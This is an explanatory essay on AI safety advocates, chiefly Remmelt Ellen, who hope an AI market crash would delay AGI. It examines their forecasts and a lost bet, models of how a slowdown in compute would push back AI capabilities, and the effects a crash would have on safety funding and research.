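# Safety advocates who would welcome an AI market crash to buy time

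## Which safety advocates would welcome an AI crash, and why?

Some people who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe hope that investment in it will collapse. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Researchers do not yet have a reliable way to make such a system pursue what its developers and users intend, a problem they call alignment. These advocates think that if AGI came later, researchers would have longer to work on alignment and governments would have longer to pass laws. They therefore welcome longer "timelines", the field's term for forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Building AI costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so they see a loss of investor confidence as a possible way to delay AGI.

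"AI crash" can mean several things. A market crash is a large, fast fall in the share prices of AI companies. An investment bust is a large, lasting fall in what companies spend on chips, data centers and research. One can happen without the other. For example, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 60% in 2022, as Todd noted in *AI stocks could crash. And that could have implications for AI safety* (2024), yet ChatGPT launched at the end of that year. An AI winter is a period of years in which funding and interest dry up, usually after disappointing progress. A deliberate slowdown is a delay that companies choose or governments impose for safety, and a pause is its strictest form. Only a deliberate slowdown requires someone to decide that AI is too dangerous to rush, whereas a bust could start with something unrelated, such as a rise in interest rates.

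### Slowing AI down on purpose

For years, even people who thought AI might kill everyone rarely talked about slowing it down. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) tried to change that. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, which studies the future of AI, thought her colleagues were applying a double standard. They had spent a decade and a half on the extremely ambitious project of designing a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they dismissed the idea of not building the dangerous machine, because that would require coordinating a lot of people.

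Much of the essay answers excuses for not slowing AI. Some people think that valuable technologies are unstoppable, and Grace responds with a list of technologies people have held back, including human cloning, nuclear energy and geoengineering. She also cites the strep A vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of it from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Others imagine that slowing AI would take something like a world government. She thinks most coordination is far more mundane, and that much of it comes from stigma, local rules and good information. Regulators would not need to understand AI very well, since clumsy rules also slow things down.

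Another objection is that AI is an arms race, so if careful people slow down, careless ones will win. Grace tests this with a game in which two players each choose whether to build. A player loses one unit by building, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other, so both should always build. If any building, by one player or both, also brings a 50% chance of a disaster in which each player loses ten units, building alone is worth −1 on average. Both players get 0 if neither builds, so neither gains by starting. But if one player is building anyway, the other loses 6 on average by joining in and 10 by holding back, so joining in is better. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and is never the better choice if it is above 90%. Grace says she invented these numbers. She argues that nobody should assume we are in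 an arms race without checking.

She also thinks a short delay could be valuable, even if enormous efforts gained only a couple of years. Each year gives the world eight billion extra person-years, and only a tiny fraction of that has to go towards something useful. Relations between rival governments might improve. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did over covid in February 2020, and a one-year delay might lead to several more years of delay.

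This argument about time carries over most easily to a crash, since a year's delay provides the same amount of time whatever causes it. Grace's definition of slowing AI includes a general loss of speed of the kind that would occur "if general funding for AI declined", and she suggests moving investment from dangerous projects to safer ones. But she is writing about what people could do on purpose, and she never discusses a bubble or a market crash. She ends with only a tentative yes even to deliberate slowing. Other people went further and welcomed a crash.

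A reviewer on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate happens, later guessed that the essay had been very influential and recalled that slowing AI became a much more common goal around the time it was published. ChatGPT had come out three weeks before the essay, so the shift may have had other causes. The reviewer ranked the essay among the most important posts of 2022 but was uneasy about what followed. The arguments that won people over tended to be about lost jobs, copyright and disinformation, and the reviewer thought that anyone who accepted them would also have to oppose a huge amount of harmless technology.

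The campaign group PauseAI wants a strict form of deliberate slowdown. PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. The industry has long since passed that threshold. PauseAI does not expect any company or country to stop alone, because the rewards for carrying on are too great, so its *Theory of Change* proposes an international treaty modeled on the bans on blinding laser weapons and CFCs.

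Joep Meindertsma of PauseAI also co-wrote *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025), which proposes a "Compute Pause Button". It would block dangerous training runs by restricting access to compute, the computing power that AI companies use to train and run their models. Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organization PauseAI US, argued on PBS's *Connections with Evan Dawson* for an international freeze. PauseAI's published case is for a negotiated pause rather than one caused by a market crash.

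### Preparing for a crash

Remmelt Ellen makes the fullest case for welcoming a crash. He posts under his first name and coordinates research on stopping or pausing AI at AI Safety Camp, a program for people new to the field. He published much of his case on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, though he says he no longer belongs to that movement. He began in August 2024 by asking readers, in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (Remmelt, 2024), what they would do differently if investment dropped massively, the public soured on AI and politicians stopped listening to AI executives.

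By October Remmelt had written his own answer, *An AI crash is our best bet for restricting AI*, the first of three posts he gathered in *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025). He feared that if companies started earning billions from large models, or if AI's abilities took off suddenly, the world would be stuck on a path to extinction. He expected a crash instead, followed by a short period in which funding dries up, the press turns hostile and AI executives lose political influence. Safety campaigners could then join environmentalists, artists, mistreated workers and opponents of deepfakes to push for limits on compute, curbs on data scraping, worker protections and product liability. He admitted that rules aimed at AGI would get harder to pass, because the public would doubt that AGI was possible, but this didn't bother him much as long as the other rules made general-purpose models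 hard to sell.

Remmelt wants a crash mainly because it would weaken the AI companies, and buying time is only a small part of his argument. Whether campaigners could exploit that weakness is a separate question. His coalition also rests on several of the grievances that made Grace's reviewer uneasy.

The second post, *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* (Remmelt, 2025), addresses the safety community and gives four reasons why the community would fail to take advantage of a crash. First, Remmelt thinks its strategy of working from inside companies and governments is already failing. He points out that OpenAI ended its superalignment team and that Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Second, he expects that after a crash, people would ridicule anyone who warned about powerful AI. Third, he argues that a new message would not fix this, because lasting reform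 needs agreement among civic groups that often oppose each other, and the safety community is too insular to broker it. Fourth, he says the community has neither the training nor the mindset for civil disobedience, which he thinks may be necessary.

Many safety advocates hope instead for a "warning shot", an AI accident or near miss frightening enough to change minds. In the first post, Remmelt named this as the one opportunity that might rival a crash, but by April 2025 he clearly preferred the crash. He argues that nobody knows when a warning shot will come or what it will look like, and that one that convinced people would mean AI was already capable of enormous harm. Even then, companies could still find backing to build supposedly safer versions. He also doesn't trust governments to act sensibly after a disaster, citing research that makes viruses more dangerous, which has continued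 even though it may have caused a catastrophe. And he would rather not wait until "lots of people might die".

This is a reasonable argument about timing, since it is easier to restrict an industry when it is weak than just after its products have proved powerful. It is weaker as an argument about the public's motive to restrict AI, because a crash would mostly give people a reason to think AI was overrated, while a warning shot would give them a reason to fear it. Remmelt told one commenter that a crash would not by itself deter the companies, and he worried that it would leave cheap chips in the hands of the researchers who stayed.

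The third post, *Crash scenario 1: Rapidly mobilise for a 2025 AI crash*, also from April 2025, considers a crash that comes too soon for advocates to build a movement from nothing. US tariffs might cause a recession, customers might cancel their subscriptions and investors might give up on companies that lose billions. Remmelt therefore asked readers to fund groups that were already fighting AI companies, so that more of their staff could work full time. One reader replied that new chips and the demand for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, ruled out an AI-specific crash until at least late 2026, and none has happened so far.

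The posts got a lukewarm reception. In the top comment on the second, Seth Herd asked why anyone would write it without saying what readers should do. Remmelt promised a plan from organizers who had led one of the largest grassroots movements in recent history. Seven months later, the page for *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* still listed only three posts, none of which was the plan. The three posts scored 26, 54 and 12 on LessWrong. On the EA Forum, the first scored 20, while Todd's post, which mostly warns that a crash could hurt safety work, scored 174. Votes are a poor measure of agreement, but nothing here suggests a large following.

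### The forecast and the bet

In August 2024 Remmelt estimated at least an 80% chance that within five years there would be "a large reduction in investment in AI" and a corresponding crash in AI companies' shares, both lasting at least three months. He later revised this estimate six times.

| Date | Chance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| August 20, 2024 | 80% or more | Over $600 billion a year in spending, little revenue and no profit at the major labs |
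| October 10, 2024 | 90% or more | None stated |
| November 11, 2024 | 80% | The incoming Trump administration's ties to tech investors |
| February 12, 2025 | 40% | How fast tech leaders had gained influence over the US government |
| February 27, 2025 | 50% | Data center deals that Microsoft canceled, and competition from the Chinese lab DeepSeek |
| March 8, 2025 | 60% | A feeling that he had overreacted in February, disappointment with OpenAI's models and a possible recession |
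| March 17, 2025 | 70% by August 2029 | Two hours spent listing the factors on each side |

Remmelt's forecast went from 90% to 40% and back to 70% in about five months, which makes it too unstable to rely on. Its terms are also loose. It requires both a market crash and an investment bust, which is demanding, but he never defined "large". He took the forecast to mean that an AI winter was coming, though three months of low spending would fall far short of a winter in the usual sense. In February 2025 he noticed that investment might fall from a much higher peak, in which case the forecast could come true while AI spending was still higher than when he first made it.

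In May 2025 Remmelt bet on a narrower version. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster, would pay $25,000 if the market crashed by the end of 2026, and Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it did not. A crash required at least two of three conditions: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's was below $400 million, and Nvidia's data center revenue fell below $8.5 billion in any quarter. Remmelt planned to give any winnings to an organizer who would rally communities against the weakened companies. He needed a one-in-six chance of a crash to break even. He first put the chance at about one in four, but lowered his estimate to one in eight within two weeks.

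He lost the bet. Early in 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* worked out that the criteria could no longer be met, because OpenAI had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025, about eight times its threshold, and Anthropic had also far exceeded its threshold. Abramovitch agreed and asked for payment.

The result is weaker evidence about the longer forecast than it might seem. Remmelt and Abramovitch settled on revenue as a compromise after failing to agree on a measure of investment, and Remmelt had said from the start that investment was more likely to collapse than subscriptions. His deadline of August 2029 is still more than two years away, and no such crash had come as of early December 2026. The revenue figures are a bigger problem for his first post, where he warned that the world would be stuck once AI companies were earning billions. If he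 meant revenue, they already are. If he meant profit, his window may still be open, but paying customers on this scale make it harder to believe the industry would be as helpless after a crash as he imagined.

### Hoping, planning and relief

Some people in the safety community have spoken cheerfully about a crash or a slowdown, but Remmelt goes further and hopes for a crash. In a reply under *Crash scenario 1*, he conceded that cheap compute and mass data collection might yet give companies very useful products, and wrote, "My hope is that there will be a market crash" before that happens.

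Commenting on Todd's post in May 2024, Ebenezer Dukakis suggested that people who are pessimistic enough about alignment might prepare for a world in which a crash comes and timelines lengthen. Dukakis added "Play to your outs", a phrase from card games that means playing a losing hand as if the card that could save it will turn up. The preparation Dukakis had in mind was investing in assets that do well when AI shares do badly, so that money would be available during the extra time. Unlike Remmelt's argument, this one is about time, and it holds only for people who think the default outcome is very bad. Another commenter, huw, answered Remmelt's original question by proposing to use a lull in tech lobbying to lock in controls on large models and international treaties. A person can make either plan without wanting a crash.

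Relief that AGI looks further off is a different attitude, and probably the most common of these. The journalist Garrison Lovely interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety for an article in *MIT Technology Review* in December 2025. The article printed only some of the interviews, but Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* describes the views of the whole group. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that August, and most of the people Lovely spoke to said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the year. "Thank God we have more time," said the AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish. He was glad of the delay, which is not the same as wanting investors to lose money. Obsolete also reports that these experts broadly saw the talk of an AI bubble as no more than a speed bump, which would give them little reason to hope for a crash.

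## How much time would a crash buy?

A fall in AI share prices would delay AI only if it made money harder for AI companies to get, the shortage left them with fewer chips and researchers than they would otherwise have had, and that slowed the improvement of their models. In 2024 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, guessed that a 50% fall in AI stocks could "maybe" add a couple of years to his estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. He gave no calculation, and the length of any delay depends heavily on what happens at each step.

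### From share prices to chips

Startups are the most exposed to a loss of confidence because they depend on money from investors. Venture capital firms often pay in installments and can stop if they dislike what they see, so a startup may run out of money in a crash even if it has already announced a funding round. The largest cloud companies, by contrast, earn steady profits from other businesses, and Todd later pointed out that their shares could therefore crash without their investment falling much. He added that this seemed less plausible than when he first wrote, because companies now borrow more of the money they spend on compute.

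A reader had put the opposite case to Todd, arguing that AI progress depends on exponential growth in compute and algorithms, which in turn require exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. A burst bubble would break that growth, the reader said, whereas it would hardly have hurt a product like the iPhone. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in investment would slow AI a lot. But he replied that past investment has already "baked in" much of the coming growth in compute, so if companies cut spending now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. His reply changed the reader's mind about whether falling investment and stalling progress would reinforce each other.

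The delay between paying for compute and using it is also getting longer. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a company needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to build a data center, and four to five years to get a new cutting-edge chip factory running. Every tenfold increase in a company's compute adds roughly a year to the delay. On the trend at the time, one company would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected these lead times to push that back to around 2035.

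So some of the delay that advocates hope for may come without a crash, and a crash would not add that part again. Lead times would also postpone the effects of a bust but make a quick recovery harder, because a company that cancels a chip factory cannot make up the lost years by paying more later.

### Money as an input and money as evidence

In October 2025, someone asked on the EA Forum whether a burst bubble would change people's minds about AGI arriving soon. One commenter replied that money is both an input to AGI and evidence about it. Companies that cannot raise money cannot train new models, and heavy investment suggests that well-informed people expect the technology to work.

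A crash buys time only in the first role, by reducing capital. If investors leave because they have learned that current methods don't work, AGI was always further away than people thought, and the crash only revealed this. Todd's estimate of a couple of years probably combines the two roles, because he expected a crash both to reduce capital and to show that investors had become less optimistic.

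How much anyone should learn from a crash depends on its cause. The commenter listed several causes that would be weak evidence about AI itself, including export controls on rare earths, trouble at Taiwan's chip factories and one struggling company's decision to quit. The commenter also said that, to be consistent, anyone who would lengthen their timelines after a collapse should have shortened them during the boom.

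### From chips to capabilities

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower growth in compute would affect what AI can do. They measured ability by "time horizon", the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months. The compute that went into AI research and training also grew exponentially. Their model has two equations. The first is

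$$Y = F(AC)$$

where *Y* is the time horizon, *C* is the compute used for training and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms. Doubling the efficiency has the same effect as doubling the compute. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *E* is the compute spent on experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *E*^λ/*A*^β. That rate stays constant only if *E*^λ and *A*^β grow equally fast, so algorithms end up improving at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute.

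Compute therefore contributes both to training and to the search for better algorithms. Because time horizon and compute both grew at constant rates in the past, Whitfill and colleagues derive that the growth rate of the time horizon is a fixed multiple of the growth rate of compute. If compute growth halves, time horizon growth halves too.

They checked part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family includes models of several sizes built with the same algorithms, which isolates the effect of training compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon should rise with compute in a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation within the groups of data points, and 95% after correcting for how efficiently each model had used its compute. With the algorithms held fixed, ten times the compute gave a time horizon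 nearly three times as long. This is modest support, since it comes from two families, most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and the line flattened somewhat at the top.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then complete one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, one-month tasks would come seven years later than on the old trend. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress towards them would fall in the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays grow, and one-week tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If compute growth halved while staff numbers kept growing at their old rate, growth in the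 time horizon would fall by about 45% instead of 50%.

The model describes a slowdown rather than a crash, because OpenAI's projected compute keeps growing throughout. It also excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so fast that progress accelerates without more chips. If one happens, the delays could be far shorter.

### A worked example

Suppose a milestone needs 64 times as much compute as companies have today, and compute grows fourfold a year. The milestone is then three years away, because 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Under the proportional model, a bust could change that date in several ways.

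| What happens to compute | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|
| Fourfold growth every year | 3 |
| No growth for two years, then fourfold a year | 5 |
| No growth for two years, then eightfold a year | 4 |
| No growth for two years, then a full return to the old trend by year three | 3 |
| Twofold growth every year (half the logarithmic rate) | 6 |

A two-year bust can cause a two-year delay or none, depending on the recovery. A full return to the old trend would take a 64-fold increase in one year, which Epoch AI's lead times make very unlikely. A partial catch-up seems more plausible. The largest delay in the table comes from slow but uninterrupted growth, so prolonged caution among investors may matter more than a brief panic.

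The example overstates the effect of the flat years. Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule describes long-run growth rates, and algorithmic progress would take time to slow to its long-run rate after compute suddenly stopped growing. In their second equation, algorithms keep improving while experimental compute stays flat, but more and more slowly.

One LessWrong contributor roughly estimated that, on an optimistic projection, models in 2031 would use 200 to 400 times the compute of those deployed at the time of writing, and that a bubble might cut that figure by up to a factor of three. At that pace, compute triples in about a year, so the delay would be up to about a year.

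### Why an early bust buys more

The AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, takes into account that AI will do some of the research. Under one team member's assumptions, AI becomes able to take over coding at an AI company in 2030. If the compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, that date moves to 2039. If growth stops at the start of 2029, it moves only to March 2031.

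The gap is so large because a bust stops new compute from arriving but leaves the existing chips running. By 2029 the companies in the simulation already have most of what they need, leaving only about a year of progress to slow. In the worked example, halving the growth rate from the start delays the milestone by three years, but halving it after two years of normal growth delays it by only one. The effect on algorithms also takes years to build up, as researchers miss experiments they would otherwise have run. Even the late stop, though, lengthens the time between automated coding and superintelligence from about 16 months to four years.

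These runs assume that growth stops for good, which is harsher than most busts. 2039 is best read as the delayed date if growth freezes early and permanently.

Another set of runs tested a tenfold cut in the compute that a company uses for experiments, AI researchers and training. Progress became about six times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is smaller than the cut because software improvement probably slows by less than tenfold. The baseline is a company whose compute and staff are frozen at their current level, so the figure cannot be converted directly into a delay against today's trend of growth.

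A startup that can no longer pay for its compute could face a cut that deep. The industry as a whole is unlikely to, because someone would still own the chips after a crash.

### Cheap chips, rich survivors and overhang

Vladimir Nesov raised the problem of those leftover chips in a comment on Remmelt's second post. AI companies can quickly cut their spending on training and research. The data centers that serve customers cost much more and need years of use to pay for themselves. A slowdown would therefore mostly hurt the cloud companies, which would have too much compute to rent out. The resulting low prices might leave AI companies no worse off.

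Remmelt conceded the point, which was why he worried about cheap chips. He expected the chips to last at least three years, and thought many of the researchers still using them would have decided that enlarging current models was a dead end. With less pressure to release products, they could try new architectures, some of which might need much less compute and data. He also accepted that companies could cut back on training, serve existing customers more cheaply and wait for investors to return.

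This is a serious objection to the claim about time, because a more efficient architecture could cancel the delay. It is also speculative. New architectures need experiments, and researchers could run more experiments after a crash only if computing prices fell faster than their budgets. There is also no glut yet. Thoelcke (2026), in *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power*, reported in November that companies renting out AI chips had customers lined up for years, even as analysts trimmed their construction forecasts.

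Some developers might hardly need cheap chips. Mitchell Porter, another commenter, noted that Google has "oceans of money", that Microsoft and Amazon could rescue OpenAI and Anthropic, and that Elon Musk could rescue xAI. China's AI developers are large technology companies or are backed by them. A third commenter, Knight Lee, expected other companies to buy failing AI companies for their teams, but still gave a 50% chance that spending on AI research would halve at some point before AGI.

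Google's money now looks more limited. Subhani (2026) reported in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* that shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell 13% after it disclosed $51.4 billion of capital spending and negative free cash flow, meaning that more cash went out than came in. Alphabet can borrow, and its revenue was up 25%, so it would very probably survive a crash. But it could survive and still be unable to triple its spending every two years, and the models above depend on growth.

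Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during an AI slowdown, building up an "overhang" of unused potential. When development resumed, someone could use it to make a big jump quickly, which Shah thinks would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. Shah was objecting to deliberate slowdowns, and a bust should create a smaller overhang than a ban on large training runs, because companies would also order fewer new chips. But the chips already in place and the ideas researchers had in the meantime would remain, so faster progress later would cancel out some of the time gained.

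### Late 2026

This autumn's falls in share prices have briefly tested the link between share prices and investment. The Nasdaq index fell 10% in the week to November 20, its worst week since March 2020, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, which makes it more expensive to borrow for data centers. Bomey's *The economy is hot, but stocks are not* (2026) reported that by November 25 Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in value since its October peak. Shares fell again on December 4. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) reported that Oracle was at its lowest price in more than three years and cited a report that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter.

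Capital spending has not fallen with share prices so far. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had over $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in all of 2026, nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*). Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signaled that they would keep spending even as investors sold their shares (Kitson, 2026, *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*).

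On November 8, Morgan Stanley kept its spending forecast for 2027, which Insider Monkey's *Morgan Stanley Says These 4 Companies Will Spend $1.6 Trillion* (2026) gave as about $1.6 trillion across eight companies. However, 金融界's *美股AI板块遭抛售后迎来抄底良机* (2026) reported that the bank expected about a fifth of the US data center projects due in 2028 to slip to 2029 because of stricter permitting after the midterm elections, not a lack of money.

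All these spending figures date from before the worst week in the markets. They show that companies kept investing through the first falls, but not what they will do if prices stay low.

Some of the arguments people made in 2024 and 2025 for expecting a bust look weaker now. In August 2024 Remmelt thought the novelty of chatbots was wearing off. *Is the AI industry in a bubble* quoted Jim Covello of Goldman Sachs, who said that year that AI had shown the most promise in making existing work, such as coding, more efficient. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argued in 2025 that scaling was running out, partly because another big increase in one kind of training would need an impossible amount of electricity. Since then AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and demand for it has kept growing.

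The financial arguments have held up better. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* pointed to poor returns for businesses that invested in AI, and to AI companies losing money while spending more on compute. Investors are still asking whether the spending will pay off. A bust that began now would therefore be weaker evidence that AGI is far away than one that followed disappointing models. Any delay it caused would have to come from the loss of funding.

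A crash would also hit an industry that depends less on human researchers than it did when most of these estimates appeared. AI now writes most of the leading companies' code and does a growing share of their research, so layoffs would slow them less. AI systems doing research still need chips to run on and experiments to learn from. In the AI Futures Model, extra coding labor can speed up research at most 15-fold because compute for experiments is limited. But the model's nine-year delay assumed that automated coding was still three years away when compute stopped growing. If it is closer, even a bust in 2027 would cause a delay more like the late bust's, which was about a year.

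## Would alignment research catch up in that time?

A delay makes AI safer only if safety research is further along when AGI arrives than it would have been otherwise. A crash might slow safety research too. Suppose a bust lasts *b* years, delays AGI by *d* years and cuts the pace of safety research by a fraction *c* while it lasts. Measured in years of research at the normal pace, the gain is

$$d - cb$$

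A two-year bust might delay AGI by only one year if the recovery is fast. Safety research would then gain half a year of work if the bust cut it by a quarter, and nothing if the bust cut it by half. A deeper cut would leave the field worse off than if there had been no crash.

### Donors who own AI shares

Todd's main worry in 2024 was that many AI safety donors also own AI shares. As far as he could tell, Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, still held shares in Meta, and other donors had stakes in Anthropic. A crash in AI shares would probably come while other shares and cryptocurrencies were falling, so donors' capital might halve just as AGI moved further away.

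Some donors hold AI shares as part of a strategy called mission hedging. They own assets that gain value when the problem they care about gets worse, so that they have more to spend when money is most needed. For example, a donor with $100 million might think fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. Investing it all in AI shares would leave the donor with $150 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow. Assets that rise in an AI crash would do the reverse, and a neutral fund would stay at $100 million. All three are worth $100 million on average, but they do different amounts of good if a dollar achieves three times as much in one case as in the other. In the table, a million dollars does one unit of good where money achieves less and three units where it achieves more.

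| What the donor holds | Average good if money achieves more when progress is fast | Average good if money achieves more when progress is slow |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 250 | 150 |
| Neutral fund | 200 | 200 |
| Assets that rise in an AI crash | 150 | 250 |

Todd leaned towards the first column. He called it a saving grace that donors would lose money at a time when the risk was probably falling. Someone very pessimistic about alignment might think that money can achieve little if progress is fast. Dukakis used this reasoning to recommend holding assets that do well when AI shares do badly. Anyone who hopes alignment will catch up during a bust has a similar reason to prefer the second column, since extra years are worth much less to a field that can't pay its staff.

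One commenter told Todd that safety donors should divest from AI companies, and compared them to climate donors who invest in oil companies. The commenter's main concern was conflicts of interest. A donor who expects AI shares to rise tenfold has a reason to put off supporting a pause, and the profits will be useless if AI kills everyone first. Todd shared this unease but thought divesting would be very expensive. If AI companies grew from 5% of the stock market to 50%, their shares would do about ten times as well as an index fund, so a donor in the fund would miss about 90% of the money. Divesting also wouldn't fully protect donors in a crash. The commenter's own wealth was mostly in cryptocurrency and startups, which might well fall at the same time.

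### Anthropic's billions

Far more money is at stake now than when they had this argument. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic repeated a pledge by its seven co-founders to give away 80% of their shares. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at about $79 billion at the last private share price. The founders can revoke it, and they have not decided who will receive the money. According to Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Anthropic listed on November 19 at a value of $1.5 trillion, which made the pledge worth $112 billion.

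If Anthropic's shares halved from that price, the pledge would lose $56 billion. It would still be worth more than in March, when Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put it at $37.8 billion. The funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion this year, though that total counts some money twice. So even half the pledge could transform the field if a small part of it went to AI safety. But many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, so a crash this winter would shrink their donations before they could make them.

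This year's funding seems to depend much less on Anthropic's share price. Manifund describes where the largest funders get their money, but gives no figure for how much of the funding depends on that price.

| Funder | Expected giving in 2026 | Link to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Mostly the money of Moskovitz and Tuna |
| OpenAI Foundation | $250 million | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
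| Longview Philanthropy | $200 million | Advises wealthy donors, whose holdings are mostly private |
| Macroscopic | $100 million | Also invests for profit in the areas it funds |
| Astralis Foundation | $100 million | Refuses money from major AI companies and their employees |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $64 million | Jaan Tallinn and Moskovitz provide nearly all of its main round |

Moskovitz matters most here. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a *New York Times* report that he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit from it. They have not named the nonprofit. Moskovitz now wants Anthropic and its rivals to slow down. Coefficient also gives away, by default, any shares it gets by investing in AI companies, to keep its policy work independent of them. These steps reduce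 the conflict of interest that worried Todd's commenter, but the money is still at risk in a crash, because Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is one of the biggest spenders on AI.

The link to AI shares is likely to get stronger. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Most of that would go to other causes, but Stan (2026) concluded in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies was coming to depend on how much those companies are worth.

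A crash could also do harm just by stopping this growth. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical safety, security and training new people in 2024, and about twice as much in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Suppose AGI is three years away and safety funding doubles every year. The field then spends 1, 2 and 4 units, or 7 in total, before AGI arrives. If a crash keeps funding flat for two years and delays AGI by one, the field spends 1, 1, 1 and 2, or 5 in total. A two-year delay would bring the total to 9, more than the field would have spent without a crash.

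The nearest precedent is the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruist causes, and Transformer reports that nonprofits lost grants they had been counting on and had to return money already received. Todd expected an AI crash to tighten funding less than that. FTX was also a fraud, whereas Anthropic has real revenue, and recipients would not have to return gifts of shares that donors had earned legitimately. Safety funding has since recovered, but with the help of an AI boom, which would be missing after an AI crash.

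The advocates with the most reason to welcome a crash may have the least funding to lose. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI were unlikely to get much of the Anthropic money, and more would go to organizations that test Anthropic's models or do alignment research.

### Would AI researchers switch to safety?

A bust would put some AI researchers out of work, and some of them might move into safety, which needs more people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* reports that Coefficient often hires fewer people than it planned to, and that each missing grantmaker usually means millions of dollars go unspent for another year. If the shortage of experienced staff is that severe, a crash could cut donors' wealth without cutting grants by as much, and it might make hiring easier. BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, offers grants of up to $200,000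 to people moving into safety or biosecurity full time.

But safety groups would have to compete with surviving AI companies for researchers from the failed ones, and researchers who joined the survivors would still be in the race to AGI. A commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expected survivors such as Google to have their pick of these researchers.

Safety teams inside AI companies would also be at risk, since they rarely bring in revenue. During the tech layoffs of 2022 and 2023, both Twitter and Microsoft cut teams that worked on AI ethics. Microsoft was investing billions in OpenAI at the time, so even a company spending heavily on AI may treat this work as optional. Two cases can't show how many people would leave or join safety work in a bust, but they make it risky to count on a net gain, especially since the nonprofits that might hire laid-off staff would be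 short of money at the same time.

### Research that would still be useful

In *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong considered what a crash would mean for alignment research. LLMs, or large language models, are the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Armstrong reasoned that if there is a bubble, LLMs are not a quick path to AGI, which will have to come by some other route. That would give researchers more time, and they might be able to use LLMs to help with alignment. He also expected many funders to move on and talented young people to lose interest in the field.

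Armstrong's advice favors research on problems that any kind of AI could have, though he does not list which research would keep its value. He points to recommendation algorithms that prey on people's weaknesses. They pursue a simple goal very effectively and cause harm nobody intended, which he regards as the alignment problem on a small scale. He also wants researchers to work out why LLMs fell short of AGI, so they can better judge whether the next method will reach it.

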